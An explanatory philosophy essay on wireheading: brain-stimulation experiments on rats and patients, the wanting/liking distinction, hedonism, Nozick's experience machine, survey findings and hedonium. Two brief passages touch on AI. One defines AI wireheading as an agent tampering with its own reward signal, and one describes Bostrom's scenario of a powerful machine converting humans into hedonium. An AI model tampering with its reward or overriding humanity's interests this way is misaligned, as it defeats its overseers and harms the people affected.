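# Wireheading and the limits of trading character for happiness

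## What is wireheading, and what have brain electrodes done?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, bypassing the activities that normally cause it. In the version that concerns moral philosophy, a surgeon offers someone an electrode that will give them endless bliss but dissolve their interests, attachments and judgement. This is the extreme case of a choice people sometimes face, when they can become happier only by changing in character. A shy man might consider therapy that would make him bolder. A woman with severe depression might consider a drug that may lift her mood but that her family fears may blunt her feeling for them. Most people recoil from the electrode, but someone who refused every change of character that would make them happier would also have to refuse therapy and recovery from depression, and as a child would have had to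 refuse growing up. The question is whether a principled limit separates these changes from wireheading.

### Terms

Well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Hedonism is the view that well-being depends only on pleasure and pain, which seems to commit a hedonist to accepting the electrode. Happiness here means how pleasant a person's experience is on balance. Psychologists often use the same word for satisfaction with life, which is a judgement, and people can be satisfied with lives that contain little pleasure. The hedonic set point is the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. If moods do drift back this way, a pay rise will not improve them for long, which is part of the appeal of acting on the brain itself.

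Character covers a person's lasting values, attachments, temperament and ways of judging and responding. Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times, however much changed. In ordinary speech, people use the same words for both. A woman who says that her husband has been a different person since his stroke means that his character has changed, though he is still the same man. So when someone turns down the electrode because "it wouldn't be me", they may mean that they would cease to exist, which would make the operation a kind of death, or that they would live on as somebody they don't want to become. Connectedness is how much a later self shares the memories, values, intentions and traits of an earlier one. Unlike numerical identity, it comes in degrees, and most adults have far more of it with themselves last week than with themselves at the age of six.

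Endorsement is a person's reflective approval of a change in themselves, given before the change, after it, or both. The timing matters because someone who dreaded the operation might be delighted with it afterwards. The threshold is the point, if there is one, beyond which a change of character is not worth the happiness it brings.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* for people with implants that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. (Researchers in artificial intelligence use "wireheading" differently, for an agent that tampers with its own reward signal.) Most of Niven's wireheads die because they stop attending to anything else. In his stories, Niven explains the habit by citing laboratory rats that pressed a lever for current and ignored food until they died. Researchers did run experiments of this kind on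 rats, but the first ones were less lethal than those Niven describes.

### The rats

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University while studying a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints Olds's 1956 account. The experimenters gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into a particular corner of a large box, and it kept going back there. By giving it another small shock for each step, they could steer it into a different corner within five minutes. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point each time and never went on to the food.

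In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats deliver the current themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing a large lever sent current to the electrode. The lever worked for three hours and was then turned off for thirty minutes, and the experimenters scored each 30-second interval by whether the rat had pressed at least once. There were fifteen rats, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, which tabulate the results. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, responded in 75 to 92% of the intervals while the lever worked and in 6 to 21% once it was off. The results depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. A rat with its electrode in the corpus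 callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, scored 6% with current and 3% without. At a few sites, rats pressed less when the current was on, as if it were a punishment.

The earlier result came from only four animals, but the effect held up as Olds extended the work. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and to 7,000 at the best sites. Olds also measured how strong a shock the rats would accept to get the current. Each rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get three more at another. Olds raised the foot-shock until the rat gave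 up. Well-fed rats running for brain current endured far stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without it.

How long the rats kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to lose interest. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had only an hour a day pressed just 1,000 times in total when Olds left the current available all day. In later experiments, animals offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day chose the stimulation to the point of starvation, so Niven's starving rats have a basis in research.

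All of these figures measure how hard a rat will work. Olds was fairly careful about this in 1956, when he wrote that the lever measured the strength of the animal's "desire". Many people went further and inferred that the rats felt pleasure. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Rats cannot report whether the stimulation feels pleasant, but human patients can be asked.

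### The patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, most of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. His best-known subject is a 24-year-old man he called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a patient with temporal lobe epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression who reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence under stimulation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes a second paper Heath published that year, which gives more detail. For limited periods B-19 had a push-button unit that let him stimulate several regions of his own brain, and he settled on the septal one. He pressed the button 1,200 times in one three-hour session, an average of once every nine seconds,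 and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested whenever the staff took the unit away.

This is about as close as the early literature comes to a real wirehead, and it is poor evidence. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, which makes his consent doubtful. Heath wanted to see whether the stimulation would lead a gay man to have sex with women, so he arranged for a prostitute. He then claimed a lasting success that a later review of his work puts in doubt. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and of reading into the data what he wanted to find. The experiment also differs from the philosophical case, in which someone accepts a change of character to get pleasure, because Heath used pleasure to try to change B-19's character.

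*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the better-documented case of a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), which reproduces much of the case history. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also gave her erotic sensations, which were strongest when she left it running at three-quarters of the maximum and added short bursts at full power. The bursts never brought her to orgasm, and she kept using them even though they caused episodes of racing heartbeat and other symptoms. At the worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with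 the device to increase the stimulation. In the last two years of the history she had frequent attacks of anxiety and depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself), and she did almost nothing.

When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body weakened and lost sensation, her verbal abilities worsened, she did better on visual and spatial tasks, and her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. They concluded that a patient can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The most telling detail for the philosophical question may be that, according to the history quoted by Mind Hacks, she at times begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break each time. It is hard to say which of these requests expressed her own view. It is also hard to describe her as happy, at least in the sense that her experience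 was pleasant on balance.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has a theory that makes sense of her behaviour. From the late 1980s he and his colleague Terry Robinson divided reward into components. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* defines wanting as the motivation to get a reward, liking as the pleasure of having it, and learning as the predictions about rewards that an animal forms from past experience. Wanting and liking usually occur together, which is why psychologists took so long to separate them.

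To show that wanting and liking can occur separately, the experimenters had to measure each one separately. They measured wanting by effort, much as Olds had, and liking by facial expressions, since rats and other animals make characteristic expressions when they taste something sweet. When researchers interfered with dopamine, a chemical messenger that Olds's successors had taken for the brain's pleasure signal, the rats' facial reactions to sugar did not change, according to the summary in *On the physiology of jouissance*. Dopamine affected wanting, while liking reactions depended on small "hotspots" that respond to the brain's own opioids.

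In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge cites experiments in which volunteers took L-DOPA, a medicine that causes dopamine surges, and did not rate their pleasure any higher. With amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge was a poor predictor of how much people liked the drug, but a much better predictor of how much more of it they wanted.

The split is not perfectly clean. In *Effects of methamphetamine on two measures of reward*, Molla, DeBrosse and colleagues (2025) gave 88 healthy adults a single dose of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another, without the volunteers or the experimenters knowing which was which. The drug, which enhances dopamine function, increased euphoria and feelings of well-being. It also acts on other chemical messengers, so the result does not show that dopamine itself produced the euphoria, but it is evidence against a simple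 rule that drugs of this kind produce only craving. The rat experiments also measure something different from what philosophers mean by pleasure. A rat's facial expressions are evidence of a brain reaction that may be unconscious, whereas hedonism is about felt pleasure.

In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) argue that diverse pleasures draw on surprisingly similar brain circuits, so a surgeon does seem to have a target for wireheading. But they also describe the circuits for wanting as large and widely distributed and those for liking as much smaller, and they doubt that the classic pleasure electrodes produced pleasure at all. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* offers an alternative explanation for the animals' behavior, that stimulation may merely set off craving, which drives them back to the lever.

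The rats may still have felt pleasure, but their frantic lever-pressing doesn't prove it, because an animal that felt only wanting would press just as fast. Much the same is true of B-19's 1,200 presses and his protests. His reports of pleasure and warmth are stronger evidence, as far as Heath's record of them can be trusted. The woman with the thalamic electrode did have erotic sensations, but according to Berridge, her wanting grew far out of proportion to them.

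It is harder to say whether stimulation could produce lasting pleasure. Olds's rats kept up their rates of self-stimulation for months, but that shows only that the current kept motivating them. The woman's case got worse over the years her history covers, and a single dose of methamphetamine can't show whether pleasure would last. Recent work on the hotspots is perhaps more promising for a would-be wirehead. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, mapped a site in the rat brain where tiny injections of certain drugs strengthen the liking reaction to sugar. But the injections amplify the pleasure of a taste already in the mouth, which is some way from producing bliss on demand. Surgeons implant electrodes for other reasons. American regulators first approved deep brain stimulation in 1997, for tremor, and most theories hold that it works by restoring function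 in disrupted circuits, as the review *Deep Brain Stimulation* explains. Some patients have nonetheless asked their doctors for more current than their treatment required.

If Heath's electrode only makes people crave the current, it offers no bliss to give up their character for. An electrode placed elsewhere in the brain might. The forum post *Are wireheads happy?* argues that a wirehead might end up desperate for the current and not happy at all, but it concedes that a device aimed at liking would differ from the familiar one only in where the probe is placed. The philosophical case assumes such a device. In it, the pleasure is real, felt and lasting, and the question is whether a person should accept it at the cost of their character. Neuroscience can show how far existing electrodes fall short of that description, but it cannot by itself settle what a person should do if one met it.

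## If pleasure is all that matters, must one accept the electrode?

J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, raised this question in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever has the best consequences, and the strictest of them count only pleasure and the absence of pain as good consequences. Smart had read about Olds and Milner's rats, and he imagined a bald man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time at a switch. Smart asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this and answered "Surely not," though he admitted that he could hardly say men were made for higher things, since evolution had not made them for anything.

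A hedonist can first object to the electrode on practical grounds. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, called a pleasure fecund if it tends to lead to more pleasure. Poetry is fecund because it holds a reader's interest for life, while heavy drinking leads to a headache. Electrode pleasure might not be fecund, since the man at the switch could neglect everything else, and the human race would die out if everyone joined him. Smart answered this objection by changing the example. His electrode operator does a full day's work at the office, spends a few hours at the switch when he gets home and suffers no after-effects. In his imagined society, medicine, farming and engineering have advanced so far that most people can live like this without hunger or disease. Smart concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this the society we have been striving for.

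Smart's operator still goes to the office, so he presumably keeps much of his character. The surgeon's electrode takes that too. Against hedonism, the objection from that electrode runs as follows:

1. How good a life is for the person who lives it depends only on the pleasure and pain in it.
2. Of all the lives open to a person, the life on the electrode has the most pleasure and the least pain.
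3. So the life on the electrode would be the best one for that person.
4. But it would not be the best one for that person.
5. So how good a life is depends on something besides pleasure and pain.

The second step is true by the description of the case, so a hedonist has to dispute either the description or the fourth step. Critics of hedonism seldom argue for the fourth step. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs a closely related objection and thinks it is persuasive only because the verdict seems obvious, even to some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism.

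The argument doesn't yet show that a hedonist must have the operation, because people can have reasons to do what isn't best for themselves. A convinced hedonist with small children could refuse the electrode for their sake. To limit the question to what is good for one person, philosophers usually suppose that everyone else is well looked after or has an electrode of their own.

### Contented but not happy

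Smart thought that some of the difficulty lay in the word "happy". By contentment he meant roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, with unconsciousness as the limiting case. Enjoyment also requires doing something one wants to do. The electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself, but Smart held that calling him happy also expresses a favourable attitude. The speaker must be content at the prospect of the operator being in that state, and at the prospect of the speaker being in it too, given the chance.

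Most people want to do things like write a book or get into a cricket team, and they would be annoyed to learn that they were to become electrode operators tomorrow, even if they knew they would be perfectly satisfied from then on. Smart compared this with a cable-car ride up a precipice. When he bought the ticket, he knew he would soon wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed if the ticket office had refused him. The electrode is the reverse case, since people don't want it beforehand but would love it once they had it.

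Smart's account explains why it sounds odd to call a wirehead happy, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to become one. Judged by how pleasant his experience is, the operator is as happy as anyone could be. On Smart's account, whether a wirehead can be called happy also depends on who is speaking. People already at their switches would be delighted at the prospect of more, so they could properly call one another happy. Smart didn't claim to have settled the matter, since he thought two utilitarians could know all the facts about the operator and still disagree, which he called an ultimate difference in attitude.

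### Haydn and the oyster

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), the British philosopher Roger Crisp describes a case that doesn't involve brain surgery. A soul in heaven has to choose between two lives on earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, win fame, enjoy good company and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. The oyster's life can be as long as the soul likes.

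If only the total amount of pleasure matters, the soul should choose the oyster's life. Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 over his life, and the oyster gets one unit a year. The oyster's total matches Haydn's after 77,000 years and exceeds it from then on. Different figures would only change when this happens, provided the oyster's yearly pleasure stays above some fixed positive amount.

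The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted the conclusion. Kraut (2024) uses "McTaggart's thesis" for the claim that a creature with no pain and only the mildest pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have more well-being than the best human life of normal length. In McTaggart's own version, the creature's life would at some point be a million times better.

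Unlike the surgeon's patient, Crisp's soul has no friends, work or opinions to lose. So if Haydn's life still seems better, the reason must be that the oyster's life lacks something, not that the soul dreads a change in itself. The weak point of the case is the length of time. Nobody can easily imagine 77,000 years, and readers who try probably imagine being bored, which the oyster never is. The electrode case avoids that problem because its pleasure is intense enough to outweigh the pleasures of an ordinary life within a normal lifespan.

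### Nozick's machines

Most philosophers have discussed a different device. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while in the tank they believe everything is really happening. In his 1989 version, they plug in for life. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He suggested that we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone long in the tank was no sort of person at all and so could not be brave, kind or witty.

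Nozick's point about character is the least convincing of these. Bramble describes a machine that improves the options a user seems to have and lets the user choose among them. Somebody on that machine could show courage in the face of an apparent danger. The machine necessarily takes away contact with reality, since the novel and the friend don't exist. The electrode does nearly the opposite. It takes away the wirehead's character, but they may know that they are lying in bed with a wire in their head, and they have no false beliefs about novels or friends.

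Nozick's machine can supply every experience of a full life, so it counts against any view on which only experience matters, whether or not the experience that matters is pleasure. The electrode can't supply those experiences, so it tests only the narrower view that pleasure is all that matters. Someone could believe that only how life feels from the inside affects well-being, and still refuse the electrode because they think the feelings of understanding a proof or missing a friend are worth having for more than their pleasantness.

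A reply that works against the experience machine may fail against the electrode. Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when a person takes it in something true. This lowers the value of delight in an imaginary novel, but it does little to lower the value of a wirehead's bliss, because the wirehead isn't pleased about anything false.

Nozick then described a transformation machine, which turns the user into whatever sort of person they would like to be, "compatible with our staying us". This answers the complaint that nobody in the tank has a character. Nozick thought that people would still not use it to become as they wished and then plug into the experience machine. He concluded that something matters besides a person's experiences and what the person is like. He next considered a result machine, which brings about in the world whatever the user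 would have brought about, and found that disturbing too. He was most troubled that the machines live our lives for us. He wrote that perhaps we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

Nozick never asked whether someone should use the transformation machine and then go on living in the real world. Nothing in his argument rules that out, and he may have thought it harmless or even admirable. A shy man who used it to become bold would meet real people and make real friends, though Nozick might have complained that the machine had made him bold without his own effort. His condition that we stay ourselves excludes some changes, but he didn't explain which, or whether he meant numerical identity or something looser. In 1989 he allowed that a short time on the experience machine might change a person in ways that benefited their real life afterwards, so he had no objection in principle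 to changing character by artificial means. Unlike the transformation machine, the surgeon's electrode turns people into something they don't want to be.

### Accepting the electrode

A hedonist can agree that the electrode would give a person the best life available. This sounds less outrageous given that well-being is only one standard by which people judge a life. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that a life can also have moral value, beauty, or the value of developing what is central to human nature. A wirehead's life scores badly on all three. People who recoil from it may be right that something valuable would disappear, but wrong that their own well-being would suffer. Nozick tried to exclude moral worries by letting everyone else plug in too, but Silverstein doubts that any change to the thought experiment could remove the other worries.

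Bramble offers a positive reason for accepting such verdicts. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he argues that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects their experience. If fame or success could benefit us without affecting our experience, he reasons, it could do so after we were dead. Yet Vincent van Gogh became enormously famous after his death, and his life was still unfortunate. Bramble assumes that if benefits must work through experience, they must work through pleasure and pain. The electrode challenges that assumption. A wirehead's experience is very different from Haydn's, so a person can hold that only experience counts and still prefer Haydn's life.

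A hedonist who says that we may refuse the electrode because it makes life ugly or undignified can still hold that pleasure is all that matters for well-being, but must accept that other things matter besides well-being. Smart's pure hedonistic utilitarian can't give this reason, because for them beauty and dignity matter only insofar as they cause pleasure.

Concern for beauty or human nature also seems unlikely to explain the recoil. A woman who learned that her daughter had agreed to the operation would probably be horrified on her daughter's behalf, and it would be strange to tell her that she was really upset about aesthetics. Nozick similarly observes that we wouldn't wish our children a life of satisfactions based on deceptions they never discovered. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Silverstein quotes, says he would want contact with reality because it would make his life better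 for him. Silverstein replies that our feelings about the different values are too mixed together for Griffin to be sure. If so, hedonists should also be less sure that these feelings are about something other than well-being.

### Explaining the reluctance away

Silverstein makes a more ambitious argument. Nozick's case shows that we care about more than happiness, but people can care a great deal about things that do them no good. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes everyone want to smoke for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, yet they refuse a cure when offered one. Their desire is strong and nearly universal, but smoking isn't good for them. They are in much the same position as the woman with the thalamic electrode, who had come to want the stimulation more than she liked it.

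Silverstein draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton to explain why we want things other than happiness. On their account, people come to want for its own sake whatever has reliably made them happy. For example, a student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, and after some years she would carry on for a while even if the enjoyment stopped. Silverstein adds the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. Over time, experience strengthens our desires for friendship and truth, weakens the desire to pursue happiness directly, and makes us wary of short cuts to happiness. That wariness serves us well in ordinary life, but the machine is a rare case in which a short cut does lead to happiness.

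The explanation fits the electrode at least as well. Most people know what heroin does to its users, and in ordinary life a person who loses their attachments and judgement usually becomes miserable. It would be sensible to have learned a horror of losing them, and that horror might persist even when someone stipulates that the result will be bliss. Sharon Hewitt makes a more cautious point, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* summarises. Thought experiments draw out judgements that we make before reflecting. We can't see where these judgements come from, and reflection may not reveal it, so we can't treat them as direct evidence of what is valuable in itself.

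The encyclopedia objects that Silverstein's argument needs pleasure to lie behind every desire, which is hard to believe. This is a little unfair, because he says in a footnote that happiness need only be a large part of the explanation. But the weaker claim undermines his boldest conclusion. He argues that hedonism must be true because it would otherwise be a strange coincidence that all our desires lead back to happiness. If many but not all of them do, there is much less of a coincidence to explain.

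Bramble asks which of our judgements about well-being are left once we discard those that conditioning or evolution can explain. Animals that enjoyed food and sex left more offspring, so evolution can explain why we think pleasure is good. A hedonist who discards the horror of the electrode on these grounds would seem to have to discard that belief as well. The hedonist might answer that anyone who feels pleasure knows directly that it is good. That may be true, but it is a separate argument that doesn't follow from the history of our desires. Bramble also says that he finds Nozick's verdict highly intuitive, although he doubts that he has any basic desire for contact with reality, so in his case at least that desire can't be what produces the verdict.

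Some people accept everything the hedonist predicts about the pleasure and still refuse it. In his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, recalls a talk in which the futurist Gregory Stock argued that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun than doing science that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

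Yudkowsky thought the value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it, and the pills provide only the joy. He didn't argue that the pills might fail or that real discovery would feel better. Because his argument is a report of his own values, it can't refute hedonism. Silverstein could say that Yudkowsky loves discovery because it has made him happy, and Yudkowsky could agree without changing his mind. To persuade him, a hedonist would have to show that this history gives him a reason to stop caring about discovery itself.

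### Are electrode pleasures the best ones?

Other hedonists deny that the electrode offers the most valuable pleasure, so they can refuse it without giving up hedonism. John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the way to compare two of them is to ask people who have experienced both. He was confident that such people prefer the pleasures that use their higher faculties, and that few people would agree to become a lower animal in return for a promise of its pleasures.

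How far this helps depends on how quality and quantity combine. Many readers have taken Mill to mean that no amount of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one. If so, Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, and better than a life on the electrode. But a minute with a good poem would then also outweigh a lifetime of lower pleasures, which few people would believe. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill wasn't committed to this, and that quality and quantity can be traded off as they can with wine. This is a more sensible view of pleasure, but it no longer rules out accepting the surgeon's electrode. If enough ordinary wine can be worth more than one glass of the best, enough bliss might be worth more than Haydn's pleasures.

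Mill's test is also hard to apply to actual electrodes. B-19 had experienced both kinds of pleasure, and he protested when the staff took his button away. Mill could reply that his judges must be equally capable of enjoying both, and that a suicidally depressed man was not. But if an electrode takes away a person's judgement, only people who had tried it briefly and recovered could qualify as judges.

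Bramble's own defence, unlike Mill's, doesn't rank pleasures by quality. He argues that bodily pleasures aren't especially pleasurable, and that we think they are because they are easy to notice. They come on suddenly and have a location in the body, and paying attention to them often makes them better. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, have no clear location, and require us to attend to the friend or the novel rather than ourselves, so we may get much more pleasure from them than we notice. He supports this with Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator whose whine has been spoiling someone's mood, though they realise how unpleasant it was only when it stops.

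Bramble adds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from earlier pleasures, contributes nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole. His example is Feldman's character Porky, who spends many contented years having sex with pigs, and whose life doesn't seem to get better the longer it lasts. The same rule also answers the oyster example, since the oyster's second century feels just like its first. If the electrode gives one unvarying bliss, the patient gets all the benefit of it fairly soon.

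Repeated pleasures do seem worth something, though. Bramble's example is a woman's enjoyment of her morning coffee. He answers that most such pleasures are subtly new each time, and that the rest refresh us for other things. But the rule is much harder to accept for pain, which his final formula treats in the same way. It implies that a second day of agony that felt exactly like the first would not in itself make a person's life worse. A hedonist could apply the rule to pleasure alone, but would then need to justify the difference.

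An engineer could also answer both of Bramble's points with a device that produced the feelings of love, discovery and music, in endless variety and at full strength, in a person who no longer loved anyone or understood anything. It is unclear whether this is possible, though Berridge and Kringelbach's evidence that diverse pleasures draw on similar brain circuits offers some support. Bramble suspects that even Nozick's machine couldn't provide the full pleasures of love, because nobody who really loved the user would be there to respond in quite the right way. But he concedes that if a machine could do it, plugging in would be best for the person. He thinks our contrary feelings would then count for little, since we can't clearly imagine how such a machine would work. His defence therefore gives a hedonist reason to refuse a crude electrode, but not a perfect one.

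### What the surveys found

For more than thirty years, philosophers relied on their own reactions to Nozick's machine and their guesses about everyone else's, until experimenters began asking people directly. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told people that they were already on the machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers (2014) tested Nozick's original and a version about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life on a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that greatly improves how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, retested the Boris story with one important change, and K. Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a machine that gives pure pleasure to every sentient being. The figures below come from Rowland and the Internet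 Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Study | The choice | Share choosing the pleasure device |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug into Nozick's machine, or not | 16% |
| Weijers | Boris: a much more enjoyable machine life, or reality | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay on the machine, or wake in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay on the machine, or wake as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug into the machine, or not | 29% |
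| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill, or not | 53% |
| Rowland | Boris: an equally happy machine life, or reality | 10% |
| Inglis | Is universal pure pleasure a good future to aim for? | 5.3% |

Nozick was right that most people would refuse the machine, since 84% of Weijers's respondents did. But about a third of those who refused rejected the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Guido Löhr (2018) found that 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality either rejected the terms or embellished the story. Some philosophers answered that they couldn't ignore their families, although the question was about their own good. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople from one version of the story to the next.

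De Brigard's results suggest that many people prefer whatever situation they are already in, a tendency known as status quo bias. Critics of Nozick often cite the finding that only 13% of people asked to imagine they were already on the machine would choose reality, but less often mention that reality in that version was a prison. When it was a comfortable life in Monaco, half chose to leave the machine, so the amount of pleasure on offer mattered as well as where people started.

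Rowland makes a similar criticism of Weijers. In the original story, Boris's life on the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. A respondent could think that reality matters for its own sake and still advise Boris to take the machine, because the extra pleasure outweighs it. So Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality. The encyclopedia's objections are that nobody could answer "equal", and that even someone almost certain of hedonism has reason to choose reality when it means giving up no happiness. Rowland anticipated the first objection. Respondents had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most wrote that reality mattered in itself. The second objection is stronger, because a preference between equally happy lives doesn't show how much happiness anyone would give up for reality. Bramble finds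 no difference in well-being between reality and a machine that feeds people exactly the experiences they would have had anyway, but most of Rowland's respondents evidently disagreed.

In *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, Stevenson (2018) suggests that people's answers vary because they are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs, and don't directly reveal what people think is good for a person. This fits the table well. People accept the machine when the alternative is prison, reject it when it offers no extra pleasure, and divide in between, as one would expect if they valued several things and weighed them differently. Nozick himself wrote that we would give up some happiness for a life that improves over time, but that vastly more happiness might change the choice.

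If that is how people reason, majority refusals of Nozick's machine count against the idea that people care only about pleasure, but they don't show that no amount of pleasure could compensate for losing reality. Crisp, who defends hedonism, thinks the debate is misdirected. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* he imagines a shared virtual world in which people really choose, make friends and understand things, and he doubts that its being virtual matters much. He thinks the serious question is whether anything besides pleasure makes a life better. One can ask that without a machine, by comparing two equally pleasant lives, only one of which contains much knowledge.

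None of these experimenters asked people whether they would give up their character for bliss. The experience pill is closest to the electrode in its method, because it changes how people feel without deceiving their senses. That 53% would take it suggests that many people have no fixed objection to artificial pleasure. But unlike the surgeon's electrode, the pill doesn't take away anyone's interests or attachments. Inglis's machine gives a constant high like that of heroin, so the life it would leave people with is closer to life with the electrode, and almost everyone rejected it. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the loss of character explains the different responses. Inglis, for example, asked about the future of all sentient beings, not about what would be best for one person.

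### Filling the universe with pleasure

Inglis's question leads to a larger version of the electrode. If pleasure is the only good and more of it is always better, there is no reason to confine it to human brains, which use most of their energy for other things. Some philosophers and futurists use the word "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The proposal is to make hedonium out of as much of the universe as we can reach.

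Smart had already written that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we ought ideally to reduce the human population to just enough people to look after many millions of placid sheep. By the same reasoning, a contented fish would be as good as a sheep, and a contented beetle as good as a fish. He found this hard to accept, but added that replacing humans with sheep could never become a live issue.

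The argument for hedonium needs both hedonism about well-being and the utilitarian claim that we should produce the greatest total well-being, whoever has it. A person who takes the electrode gives up their character but gets the bliss, whereas people who make way for hedonium get nothing, because the pleasure belongs to something else. Someone could therefore think the electrode is a good trade and hedonium a terrible one.

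A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, and adds them up across all beings, has little basis for refusing the electrode. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that classical utilitarians are committed to spreading blissful matter, or hedonium, as far as possible. Pearce himself gives priority to ending suffering, and would rather use biotechnology to raise people's mood while leaving them able to respond to good and bad events. Yudkowsky's objection to Stock's pill is stronger here, since a universe of hedonium would contain joy but no discoveries.

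Nick Bostrom takes up the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), asking what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and a very powerful machine did whatever is morally best. It might convert everything within reach into hedonium, including human beings. Bostrom suggests that we could allow this almost everywhere and keep a small preserve for ourselves, such as the Milky Way. This would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure, but a strict utilitarian would still have to count it as a loss.

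## Why not refuse every change of character?

Someone who rejects the electrode could adopt a rule never to give up any of their character for happiness, but that rule would also exclude too many other changes. It does have some advantages. It needs no theory of what makes a life good and no ranking of pleasures, and it applies as firmly to a perfect device as to a crude one.

### Four changes of character

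A six-year-old boy loves dinosaurs, can't bear to be away from his mother and thinks it unfair when he loses at cards. By thirty he will have outgrown nearly all of this, which is probably the largest change of character he will ever go through. But children don't grow up in order to be happier, and plenty of adults were happier at six. Any happiness that growing up brings is a by-product, so strictly speaking the rule permits growing up.

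This doesn't help defenders of the rule much if they adopt it because they think no amount of happiness could make up for losing one's character. The loss should then be just as bad when it happens for some other reason, or for no reason. Growing up changes a person's character, so they would have to regard it as a disaster. They might say instead that the loss is bearable but that trading character for happiness is a mistake. They would then need to explain what is wrong with the trade when people actually make it.

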